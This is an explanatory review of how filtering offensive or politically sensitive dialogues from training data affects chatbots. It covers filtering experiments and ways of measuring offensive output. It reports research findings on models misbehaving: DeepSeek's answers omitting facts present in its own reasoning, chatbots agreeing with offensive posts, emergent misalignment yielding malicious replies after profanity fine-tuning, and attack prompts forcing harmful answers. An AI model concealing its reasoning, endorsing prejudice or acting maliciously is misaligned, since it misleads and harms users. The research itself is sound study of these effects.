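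Word lists differ in what they miss. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a list drawn from a hate speech database, and it removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. Its five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and, unexpectedly, "married to".

Dodge and colleagues warn that models trained on such a corpus will work poorly on text by and about the people whose text was removed most, and they advise against using word lists to filter web pages. Their warning is a prediction, because their audit examined only the corpus and not models trained on it.

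The word lists used to filter Chinese dialogues for LCCC and EVA deliberately include dialect words, so dialogues containing those words were removed. Neither team reports how many dialogues were lost this way or who wrote them. A chatbot trained on the remaining dialogues would have seen fewer examples of writing in Cantonese or Sichuanese, for instance.

### What goes when political words go

Removing dialogues that contain politically sensitive words takes out news, history and polite questions along with abuse, because such a word may indicate only the subject, while a dirty word at least suggests rudeness. If a list contained 选举 ("election"), it would flag a pupil's question about the election for class monitor. If it contained an official's name, praise, complaints and exam questions that mention the official would all be removed.

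Chinese standards show that this concern is real. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft standard on labelling training data as *Cybersecurity Technology*. According to a note in the translation, the draft's definition of safety covers physical harm and disinformation, but also criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The 2025 national standard on generative AI includes "harming the national image" among the risks that companies' keyword libraries should cover.

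The closest evidence on how removing dialogues affects a model is a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts, described in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). They trained word embeddings on two encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which the state censors heavily, and Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Democracy, elections and collective action had more negative associations in the embeddings from Baidu Baike than in those from Chinese Wikipedia.

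So censored text can change what a model learns about a subject that the text still mentions. But the encyclopedias have different writers and rules, and censorship includes pressure on what people write as well as deletion. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the dialogues containing political words from one corpus.

Studies of finished chatbots can't show what was lost by removing flagged dialogues from the training data. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer for only 12, but its answers often differed from the reasoning it had written first, especially on prompts about the Chinese government. The answers tended to omit words from the reasoning that related to facts, transparency and governance. If the reasoning contains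 something that the answer leaves out, the training data can't have lost it completely.

Later training and filters on the running service can also suppress political content, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of Chinese models use both. It also describes earlier research in which DeepSeek's R1 avoided political questions in several languages, as did models trained on its outputs. A filter on the service alone would not explain this, but training choices other than deleting text could.

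Models from outside China also omit political information. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or selective omissions in all of them, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's own country.

### Why developers still filter, and what they use

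Developers have good reasons to filter despite these losses. Checking each reply with a separate classifier instead takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier out. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason to make the model itself safer. They add that the large first-stage corpus also needs cleaning, because a model that learned offensive language from it can still use that language after training on clean dialogues.

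In China, the 2025 standard requires companies to filter all their training data. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that separate rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the draft of these rules called for rigorous cleaning and labelling of training data, and for datasets that reflect state-mandated core values and traditional Chinese culture. A developer who dropped filtering to preserve more dialect or political discussion could therefore have trouble offering the chatbot to the public.

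China's 2025 standards still call for keyword libraries alongside classifiers and manual checks. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the companion standard for training data also requires developers to record where each sample came from. An auditor could use those records to check whether a filter had removed far more from one website or community than from another.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models, the latest published in 2024. Some developers, including those of Qwen, Gemma and the open corpus Dolma, used classifiers to find toxic text. Falcon's developers blocked whole websites, and BLOOM's asked language communities to choose sites worth including. The reports for ten models in the survey's table, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention how developers filtered harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that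 interest had shifted from cleaning the data to correcting the model afterwards.

In their experiment, classifiers removed less text than C4's list, under 1% of mentions for every group. But the classifiers often disagreed, and one flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged as hate speech. All three removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, though for one the difference was tiny.

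Filters for general quality were a poor substitute because they kept a larger share of the sentences that the lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. A filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia retained 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. Another, which kept pages resembling those whose links were popular on Reddit, retained 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

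Some developers label offensive text and keep it. Meta's team detected toxic text for Llama 3 but didn't remove it, and used the detection results later. Xu and colleagues describe a dialogue version in which a classifier marks every training reply as safe or unsafe, and the finished chatbot always runs with the marker set to "safe". A conversation about contraception that is wrongly flagged stays in the corpus, though the classifier's mistakes still affect what the model learns.

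China's standard gives companies little reason to check whether they have removed harmless dialogues from their training data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the general standard, includes a recommended test of whether a chatbot refuses too much, with at least 500 questions it should answer on subjects such as China's history, customs and ethnic groups. But the content tests for training data limit only the harmful material that remains, so a company could delete every dialogue that mentions an election and still pass them.

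## Training models that differ only in their data

To find out whether removing flagged dialogues changes a chatbot's wording, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their data. The 2020 comparison of STC and LCCC models fell well short of this. A complete test requires training the same model many times, which is expensive. None of the experiments on offensive text described below meets every requirement of such a test.

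### What to hold fixed

| Feature of the experiment | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and size | One model imitates its training text more closely |
| Same starting weights | One model learned the words from earlier text, such as novels |
| Same amount of training text | One model trained for longer |
| Same prompts and decoding settings | One model received ruder prompts, or its settings let through more rare words |
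| Several random seeds | The gap is due to luck |
| A control model whose data lost dialogues at random | Losing any dialogues would have had the same effect |

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, including the order of the training examples and, if the model is trained from scratch, its initial weights. Researchers should train both models in a pair with the same seed, then repeat the training with other seeds.

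*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one model on different text late in the first stage of training, put them all through the same post-training, and scored how far their refusals of harmful requests had eroded (lower is better). On one test, copies trained on 219 million tokens of safety-related text scored 30.1, with a spread of 3.2 across three seeds, while copies trained on ordinary web text scored 35.3, with a spread of 1.2. Because results varied this much between seeds, a comparison of one run of each could easily have shown a gap of 2 points or 9.

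Filtering shrinks a corpus, which makes it hard to hold the amount of text fixed. If both models go through their corpus once, the one with the filtered corpus trains on less text, and if both train for the same number of steps, it sees its text more often. The 2026 experiment also repeated text, using its 219 million tokens more than once to match 500 million tokens of web text. Repetition explained little of the difference, because on another test a single pass scored nearly the same as repeated passes (35.3 compared with 35.7), while the model trained on web text scored 51.2.

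Deleting flagged dialogues also shrinks the corpus, and a developer can control for this by deleting the same number of dialogues at random from a second copy. If 3% of a million dialogues are flagged, one copy would lose the 30,000 flagged dialogues and the other would lose 30,000 random ones. Both would then have 970,000 dialogues, but about 3% of the second copy would still be flagged. Flagged dialogues tend to be longer, so the random ones should match them in length. Any difference between the two models would then come from which dialogues the developer deleted.

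Even this design doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because flagged dialogues also differ from others in subject and mood. A stricter test would keep every dialogue and change only the offensive words.

### Filtering Reddit and the web

Xu and colleagues came fairly close to the matched design in 2020. They trained dialogue models with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit conversations, using either the whole corpus or one of their two filtered versions, which left out flagged examples or everything by frequent offenders. Each model then replied to 2,000 Reddit conversations:

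| Training data | Share of corpus kept | Replies with a listed word | Replies flagged by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Without frequent offenders | 30% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| Without flagged examples | 70% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

About 86 replies from the first model contained a listed word, compared with 22 from the last. The choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Xu and colleagues report only one model per corpus, so they can't rule out that random variation in training caused it.

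Xu and colleagues also didn't train a control model on a corpus with examples removed at random, but their two filtered versions partly make up for this. The model trained on the corpus that lost 70% of its examples was ruder than the one trained on the corpus that lost 30%, so the amount removed can't be the main cause of the drop in offensive wording. The word list is a fairer measure here than in the 2020 Weibo study because Xu and colleagues filtered with a classifier, not with the list. By that measure, filtering out flagged examples cut offensive wording to about a quarter.

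Later training on polite text also had a large effect. A bigger model trained on the unfiltered Reddit data wrote a listed word in 4.9% of replies, which fell to 1.7% after fine-tuning on conversations between paid participants. After the same fine-tuning, the small model trained without flagged examples wrote one in 0.9% of replies. The paper gives no figure for a small model trained on unfiltered data and then fine-tuned, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit of filtering remained.

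Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested filters on web text. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each for the same number of steps (about 185 billion tokens). They started with a version of C4 that still contained the pages its usual word list removes, and applied that list to one copy. They filtered other copies with Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, removing pages above a chosen score.

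Each model then generated 25 continuations of every prompt in a set of web excerpts. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic, meaning that Perspective API scored it at 0.5 or higher. The last column covers a separate set of prompts about gender, race and religion, and gives the share of all continuations that were toxic.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Other prompts | Prompts about identity |
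|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% |
| Word list | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% |
| Pages scoring above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| Pages scoring above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% |

The results for the score-based filters are partly circular, as in the 2020 Weibo study, because Perspective API both filtered the pages and scored the outputs. The word-list row doesn't have this problem and still shows a clear drop in toxicity. On the Pile, the list reduced toxic continuations of toxic prompts from 88.9% to 76.1%. Removing all pages that scored above 0.3 reduced them only to 78.5%, although it discarded more data. So a crude list that removes many harmless pages can still make a base model less toxic.

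Longpre and colleagues trained each model once and didn't include a control with randomly removed data either. But their other filters suggest that shrinking a corpus doesn't by itself make a model less toxic. Toxic continuations became more common when they removed the pages least like Wikipedia and books, even though the strictest version of that filter discarded more than half the data. Removing the pages most like Wikipedia and books also increased toxicity.

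Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned each model to recognise hateful or offensive text, and found that filtering out toxic pages made the models worse at it. On the hardest of four tests, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score fell from 84.2 without a filter to 75.6 with the strictest one. The model trained without the least toxic pages was the best at recognising such text. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers prioritise recognition when choosing first-stage data, since they could reduce toxic output by other means later.

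### Adding 4chan to C4

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took up that suggestion and also studied their models after post-training. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 and varying amounts of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models with different random seeds at each step.

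The C4 text was the same for every model, so none did worse because it had seen less clean text. But the total training data grew with the 4chan share, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion.

The team tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen because an older model tended to complete them offensively. The team scored the continuations with Perspective API, and the scores are reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

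The base models were more toxic when trained on more toxic data, as the theory of carry-over predicts. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

After post-training, the order reversed. The team tried several methods:

| Treatment of the base model | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity: C4 only | Real Toxicity: 10% 4chan |
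|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning is further next-word training on instructions and good answers. Preference training here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Steering shifts some of the model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it writes, without changing its weights.

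The gap after supervised fine-tuning is small and could be due to chance, since there were only two seeds. The gap after preference training is much larger, at 11 and 17 points. It also doesn't depend on picking the best share of 4chan data, since every share tested with DPO, from 5% to 20%, gave lower toxicity than no 4chan data. Preference training barely lowered toxicity in the model pretrained only on C4.

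The 4chan model's advantage under steering is less clear, because steering also damages a model's ordinary writing. Li and colleagues measured the damage as loss on web text, which was about 2.6 before steering. Strong steering raised it to 2.88 for the C4 model and 3.23 for the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered C4 model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

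### A separate place for toxicity

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a network stores what it learns. A network can represent a feature of text, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It needs more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and changing one feature then disturbs others. They call this overlap entanglement and measure it for a feature *i* as

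$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is the direction of a feature, with length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

They first tested the idea on a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, where the largest of the 12 entanglement values can't be below about 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, but it fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8 as the team added examples of that group. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in a way that overlaps with something unrelated, so that suppressing one harms the other.

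In the language models, the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the output of one small part of the network. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the C4 model. More importantly, the 4chan model had more parts with very accurate probes, and steering acts on the 30 parts whose probes are most accurate.

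The probes support the explanation by showing that toxicity was easier to read from the 4chan model, but they don't show that this is why preference training worked better on it. They also compared only the two extremes, while the steered models were least toxic at 10%, which lies between them.

4chan differs from C4 in more than its wording, so the design leaves another explanation open. It consists of short posts, mostly about politics, in which people answer each other, while C4 is text from web pages. Perhaps training on arguments and replies made the models respond better to later training on conversations. A third set of models, trained on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum text, would test this.

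The extra text is a smaller concern. Li and colleagues report a comparison of models after equal numbers of training tokens, but only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and not on toxicity. MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, while guessing would give 25%.

The team also attacked the models with prompts that a program generated to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4 model. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

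These models are small by current standards, and a corpus that is one-tenth 4chan is unusual. Li and colleagues say the best share has to be found by experiment for each model. The Chinese dialogue models of 2020 had no preference training, so the base-model results apply to them, and those results agree with the earlier filtering experiments. For a chatbot that will go through preference training, a higher share of flagged text in the first-stage data doesn't by itself predict ruder replies.

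### Rude dialogues at the fine-tuning stage

Offensive dialogue can also enter later, when a company fine-tunes a finished model on its own conversations, and first-stage filtering may then offer little protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different first-stage data, one of them filtered, that were each fine-tuned on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. All four then behaved badly well beyond those subjects, including models that had behaved better before fine-tuning. The experiment varied the first-stage text about AI, so it is only indirect evidence about offensive text.

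Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimus*, tested offensive dialogue directly. They fine-tuned three models on 40,000 pairs of messages and replies, of which 12,000 (30%) had offensive replies. The offensive pairs came from Reddit and other dialogue collections, including conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The rest were polite pairs from PERSONA-CHAT. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on polite pairs alone. They ran each version three times and scored replies to 1,000 toxic messages:

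| Model | Toxic replies, no offensive training pairs | Toxic replies, 30% offensive training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 400 million parameters | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| BART, 140 million parameters | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 8.8% | 50.8% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that scored the replies caught only 60% of toxic examples. Llama 2 Chat became the most toxic even though Meta had trained it to be safe. Cheruvu and colleagues used a different fine-tuning method for it than for the other models, so the result doesn't show that larger or safer models are easier to make toxic.

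Even models trained on offensive pairs gave almost no toxic replies to polite messages. The models had learned from their training pairs to reply rudely to rude messages and politely to small talk. The polite test messages came from the same collection as the polite training pairs, so other harmless messages might have drawn toxic replies more often.

A second experiment concerned the models' behavior more than their wording. In 10% of the training pairs, the reply agreed with an offensive remark, expressed a prejudice, or ignored a sign of danger such as a hint at self-harm. The share of such replies from Llama 2 Chat rose from 13.1% to 59.6%. A word list would miss much of this change, in both the training data and the outputs, because none of these replies requires a swear word.

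Filtering out the offensive pairs before fine-tuning only partly worked. With the best of three classifiers, the share of toxic replies from Llama 2 Chat in the first experiment fell from 50.8% to 28.2%, still far above the 8.8% for polite data. When Cheruvu and colleagues instead kept the flagged messages and replaced each flagged reply with a stock apology, the rate fell to 0.9%. The classifier missed the same pairs both times, so the further drop came from showing the model how to respond to abuse. This is good evidence for Xu and colleagues' argument that deleting rude exchanges leaves a chatbot unprepared for them.

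How a developer labels offensive replies can matter as much as how many there are. Xu and colleagues trained a single model on replies that were each marked "safe" or "unsafe". The model used a listed word in 0.9% of its replies when the marker was set to "safe", compared with 22.8% when it was set to "unsafe".

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect with ordinary instructions. The experiment trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, on toxic, persuasive replies from a Reddit debating forum. For some versions, the training prompts included an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". With four of the five instructions tested, the trained model scored lower for harassment than a baseline method did, and more strongly worded instructions worked better. An unrelated instruction, such as to answer in English, helped less. This is consistent with how next-word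 training works, since training can fit a rude reply without making the model ruder in general if the instruction makes that reply probable.

### Swearing with the facts left alone

In the experiments so far, offensive training text differed from polite text in content as well as wording. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to change only the wording. One model explained topics from Wikipedia, and another rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models checked each rewrite and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a culture or added speculation, which left about 2,000. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these rewrites and a control model on the original answers.

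The question was whether training on swearing would also change a model's other behavior. Training on one narrow task can make a model behave badly elsewhere, a surprising result called "emergent misalignment". Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Those models still refused openly harmful requests but behaved badly on many subjects unrelated to code.

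The profane model swore freely in answer to ordinary questions, so the wording clearly carried over from its training data. An automatic judge also rated many of its replies as misaligned, but much of this was because the judge penalized swearing itself. For example, it gave a harmless but profane description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100. Instructing the judge to ignore profanity and switching to a different judge model reduced this bias but did not remove it.

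The author then read the 75 replies with the worst ratings and marked 10 as clearly malicious and 2 as merely selfish. The control model produced no malicious replies. In one of the bad replies, the model responded to the offer of a wish by demanding to know where a woman had gone, describing her in degrading sexual terms. Most of the others were crude or odd. One told a bored user to stop whining and say what the problem was, then offered to help.

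So behavior changed as well as wording, though much less than the automatic scores implied. The author thinks all the replies fit the kind of person who swears a lot. This is consistent with the explanation in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow training can make a model take on a different character. If people who swear in the first-stage data are also more often hostile or crude, training a model to swear could make those traits more likely too.

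The experiment was small and its controls were incomplete. The author fine-tuned the control model on all the original answers, including those whose rewrites had failed the checks, so the two models trained on different amounts of text. The author doesn't mention repeating the runs with other seeds. The profane model was also less coherent, so some of its strange replies may come from lost ability rather than misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of emergent misalignment, and adds that measured rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup.

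OpenAI ran experiments with better controls, but used bad advice instead of swearing. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in the same subject, with three seeds for each, and only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. Data written by people caused it only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Rude replies collected from a forum are also written by people, so they may change a model's behavior less than machine-written examples do.

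In *megasilverfist's shortform*, megasilverfist, who ran the profanity experiment, later compared the internal changes in several misaligned models and found that those caused by profanity formed a separate cluster. If that holds up, a remedy for one kind of misalignment may not work for the other. OpenAI found that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code, but the profanity post doesn't include a similar test on the swearing model.

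## Counting listed words in what the models write

To compare two trained models, a researcher gives both the same prompts and checks their replies against a word list. The result depends on the training data, but also on the prompts, the decoding settings, and the number and length of the replies.

### Polite prompts and rude ones

After building COLD, Deng and colleagues used about 32,000 of its comments as prompts for five Chinese models. CDialGPT-Base and CDialGPT-Large are chatbots that the 2020 team trained on LCCC. EVA is the later chatbot whose developers also cleaned its dialogues with a word list. CPM-Generate is a general language model with 2.6 billion parameters, and the fifth model is a distilled version of it. COLD's classifier then judged every output:

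| Model | Offensive after inoffensive prompts | Offensive after offensive prompts | Offensive overall | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-Generate | 21.0% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 46 |
| CPM-Generate, distilled | 11.9% | 33.9% | 22.8% | 53 |
| CDialGPT-Base | 5.3% | 20.5% | 12.8% | 20 |
| CDialGPT-Large | 5.4% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 18 |
| EVA | 3.2% | 18.6% | 10.8% | 13 |

CDialGPT-Large was almost four times as likely to reply offensively to an offensive prompt as to an inoffensive one, so its overall rate depends on the mix of prompts. About half the prompts were offensive. If only 2% had been, its overall rate would have been 5.7% instead of 12.8%. CPM-Generate's would have been 21.5%, so the ratio between the two models' rates would have risen from 2.5 to 3.7. Reporting separate rates for offensive and inoffensive prompts avoids this problem.

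The inoffensive prompts came from COLD, whose comments are mostly about race, gender and region. Comments arguing against prejudice drew offensive replies especially often. To find out why, Deng and colleagues put 103 terms for groups of people into nine sentence patterns and collected 20 outputs from CPM-Generate for each of the 927 prompts. "I hate" plus a group led to offensive text 76% of the time, compared with 75% for "I don't hate" and 49% for "I like". The rate for a group's name alone was about the same as for "I like". The word "hate" seems to have affected the outputs far more than whether it was negated. All these rates are high partly because the outputs could be up to 200 tokens long.

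Mi and colleagues wrote about 160 provocative prompts in each of three categories. "Harmful" prompts asked, for example, whether self-harm is a good thing, "offensive" prompts included declarations of hatred for a group, and "controversial" prompts asked for opinions on subjects such as war or religion. Each model gave two replies to every prompt, and human readers labelled each reply as irrelevant, safe or unsafe.

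Many replies were irrelevant: 41% of those from the 2020 model trained on LCCC-large, 41% from EVA, 24% from EVA2.0, and 7% and 4% from the smaller and larger PanGu-Bot. Mi and colleagues excluded these and calculated what share of the rest were unsafe. EVA2.0 had the lowest share, followed by the two PanGu-Bots. The PanGu-Bots did relatively well on controversial prompts, but EVA2.0 was safer on the other two kinds.

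Leaving out irrelevant replies can change which model looks safer. Suppose half of the relevant replies from each of the 2020 model and the larger PanGu-Bot were unsafe. Unsafe replies would then make up 29% of all replies from the 2020 model and 48% from PanGu-Bot, so the 2020 model would look safer only because more of its replies were irrelevant. For example, when someone asked how to buy poison, it replied, "I'm like that too." Counting listed words has the same weakness, because an off-topic reply with no listed words counts as clean.

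### Agreeing with an offensive post

A chatbot can also learn from its training data to agree with offensive posts. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. They added a reply from Microsoft's DialoGPT and one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to each thread. Five paid readers labelled whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the comments before it.

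Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments but only 13% of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to answer it, which would leave a corpus of replies with a lot of agreement and little criticism. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

The readers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for stance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baheti and colleagues therefore counted a label if at least two of the five readers chose it. On 40 threads that another annotator had labelled carefully, the combined labels matched that annotator's well, with F1 scores above 0.9.

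Deng and colleagues found similar replies in Chinese. When a user complained that a classmate from Henan loved swearing at people, a CDialGPT model replied, "Be more subtle, don't say it out loud." When another user called some people disgusting scum, EVA replied that it had thought so too. COLD's classifier missed both replies because it classified them without the user's message. A word list would miss them too, so people need to read each reply with its prompt.

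### Longer replies contain more words

Across all prompts, CPM-Generate produced offensive outputs 2.5 times as often as CDialGPT-Large (32.1% against 12.8%). Its outputs were also 2.5 times as long. Dividing each rate by the average length gives about 0.7 percentage points per character for both models.

This is a rough calculation, because a share of outputs can't keep growing in proportion to length. A better one assumes that every character has the same small chance *h* of making the output offensive. The offensive share of outputs with *L* characters is then

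$$1-(1-h)^{L}$$

If CDialGPT-Large kept its value of *h* but wrote as much as CPM-Generate, 29% of its outputs would be offensive, close to CPM-Generate's 32%. On inoffensive prompts, the same calculation gives 13% for CDialGPT-Large and 21% for CPM-Generate, so a gap remains. This result is less certain because Deng and colleagues report only one average length for each model across both kinds of prompt.

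Output length doesn't fully explain the differences in offensiveness between models. The distilled version of CPM-Generate wrote the longest outputs but was less offensive than the original. EVA had the lowest rate per output but the highest per character, at 0.8 points. Deng and colleagues suggest that CDialGPT and EVA scored lower because their developers had cleaned the training data and because the models wrote less. In a separate test, CPM-Generate's offensive share rose when the team allowed longer outputs.

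With a word list, the simplest remedy is to report hits per 1,000 characters as well as the share of replies flagged. Another is to score only the first 20 characters of each reply, so that the same amount of text is checked for both models unless a reply is shorter than that.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7, which cut a 2% chance of an insult to about 0.4% in the earlier example, can also widen the gap between two models. If a model choosing between two words gives the insult a probability of *p* at a temperature of 1, its odds at temperature *T* are

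$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose one model gives the insult a probability of 2% and another gives it 0.4%. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 0.38% and 0.038%. The gap grows from fivefold to tenfold because 5 to the power 1/0.7 is about 10. If two models differ fivefold at 0.7, then, their original probabilities may differ only about threefold. The 2020 team's fivefold figure could therefore partly reflect the temperature.

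A lower temperature doesn't always reduce swearing. After a rude prompt, an insult may be the most likely next word. If its probability is 60%, a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 64%.

A top-p threshold can distort the comparison even more. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and two models each choose between an insult and a single harmless word. If the first model gives the insult a probability of 12%, the insult remains an option. If the second gives it 8%, the insult is dropped, because the harmless word's 92% already exceeds the threshold. The first model will then sometimes produce the insult and the second never will, although their probabilities differ by only four percentage points.

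Mi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the same settings for every model. They also penalized repeating phrases from the conversation, which makes a model less likely to repeat a user's insult. Baheti and colleagues used top-p sampling for DialoGPT and GPT-3 but beam search with a minimum length for Facebook's BlenderBot, so their comparisons with BlenderBot also reflect the difference in decoding method.

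A researcher can compare what two models learned by sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding any words. Finding out what users will see requires sampling with the finished chatbot's settings. The two tests may give different ratios, and both can be correct.

### How many replies are enough

Suppose that a word list flags 45 of 1,000 replies from one model and 9 of 1,000 from another. The ratio is 5, but another 1,000 replies from each model would probably give a different ratio. With *a* flagged replies out of *n*₁ and *b* out of *n*₂, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio *R* runs from *R*/*k* to *R* × *k*, where

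$$k=\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)$$

Here *k* is about 2, so the interval runs from about 2.5 to 10. The first model almost certainly writes listed words more often, but the true ratio could be well below or above 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count of 9, the same number of dirty words the 2020 team found in its 1,000 samples. With 450 and 90 flagged replies out of 10,000 each, the interval would narrow to 4.0 to 6.3.

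The formula assumes that the replies are independent. If a researcher collects 25 replies to each of 40 prompts, one provocative prompt could account for 20 of the 45 flagged replies. The researcher can allow for this by repeatedly drawing 40 prompts at random from the original 40, with replacement, and recalculating the ratio each time from all the replies to the drawn prompts. The spread of these ratios then shows how much the result varies with the choice of prompts.

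Counting hits instead of flagged replies adds another problem, because a reply that repeats an obscenity ten times counts ten times. The interval also covers only one trained copy of each model, so it leaves out variation between random seeds.

### Why one word list is not enough

A count made with the list used to clean the training dialogues misses any insult not on that list, so researchers also need a different list, a classifier and human readers.

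Baheti and colleagues' ToxiChat collection of Reddit threads shows how much word-list counts can differ from readers' judgments. Their readers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, compared with 389 of GPT-3's. The team then searched the offensive replies for 378 bad words, phrases and patterns. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a listed item, compared with 39.6% of GPT-3's and 66.5% of those by Reddit users.

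These percentages correspond to 6 replies from DialoGPT and 154 from GPT-3. By that count, GPT-3 would look about 26 times as offensive as DialoGPT, but readers found it only 2.2 times as offensive. Baheti and colleagues attribute DialoGPT's low profanity to the blocklist its developers used on the training data. The test used a different list, but two lists of English obscenities will share many entries. Testing with a different list can therefore still exaggerate the effect of cleaning if both lists cover the same kind of word.

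The team also generated replies to 500 offensive threads and asked people to judge the replies to 250 of them. Two of the models were versions of DialoGPT that the team had trained further to give safe and neutral replies. One was trained only on such replies, and the other learned markers for different kinds of reply.

| Model | Contains a listed item | Offensive, by classifier | Offensive, by readers | Agrees, by readers |
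|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 5.6% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| BlenderBot | 7.8% | 19.6% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, safe and neutral replies | 4.0% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| DialoGPT, markers | 8.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 21.6% |

BlenderBot used listed words slightly more often than DialoGPT, but the gap could be due to chance, and BlenderBot's replies were almost twice as long. Readers judged its replies about half as offensive as DialoGPT's, but also judged that it agreed with offensive comments more often than any other model in the test. It often began a reply with a phrase such as "I know right?" No single measure would be enough to choose the best-behaved chatbot.

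Baheti and colleagues selected the training replies for the two retrained versions with the same classifiers that later scored the models, which can exaggerate the benefit of retraining. Training on safe and neutral replies cut offensive replies by 39% according to the classifier, but by 29% according to readers. For agreement, the reductions were 35% and 19%. Readers saw only half of the threads, so some of the difference may be chance, but reusing the classifiers would produce a difference in the same direction.

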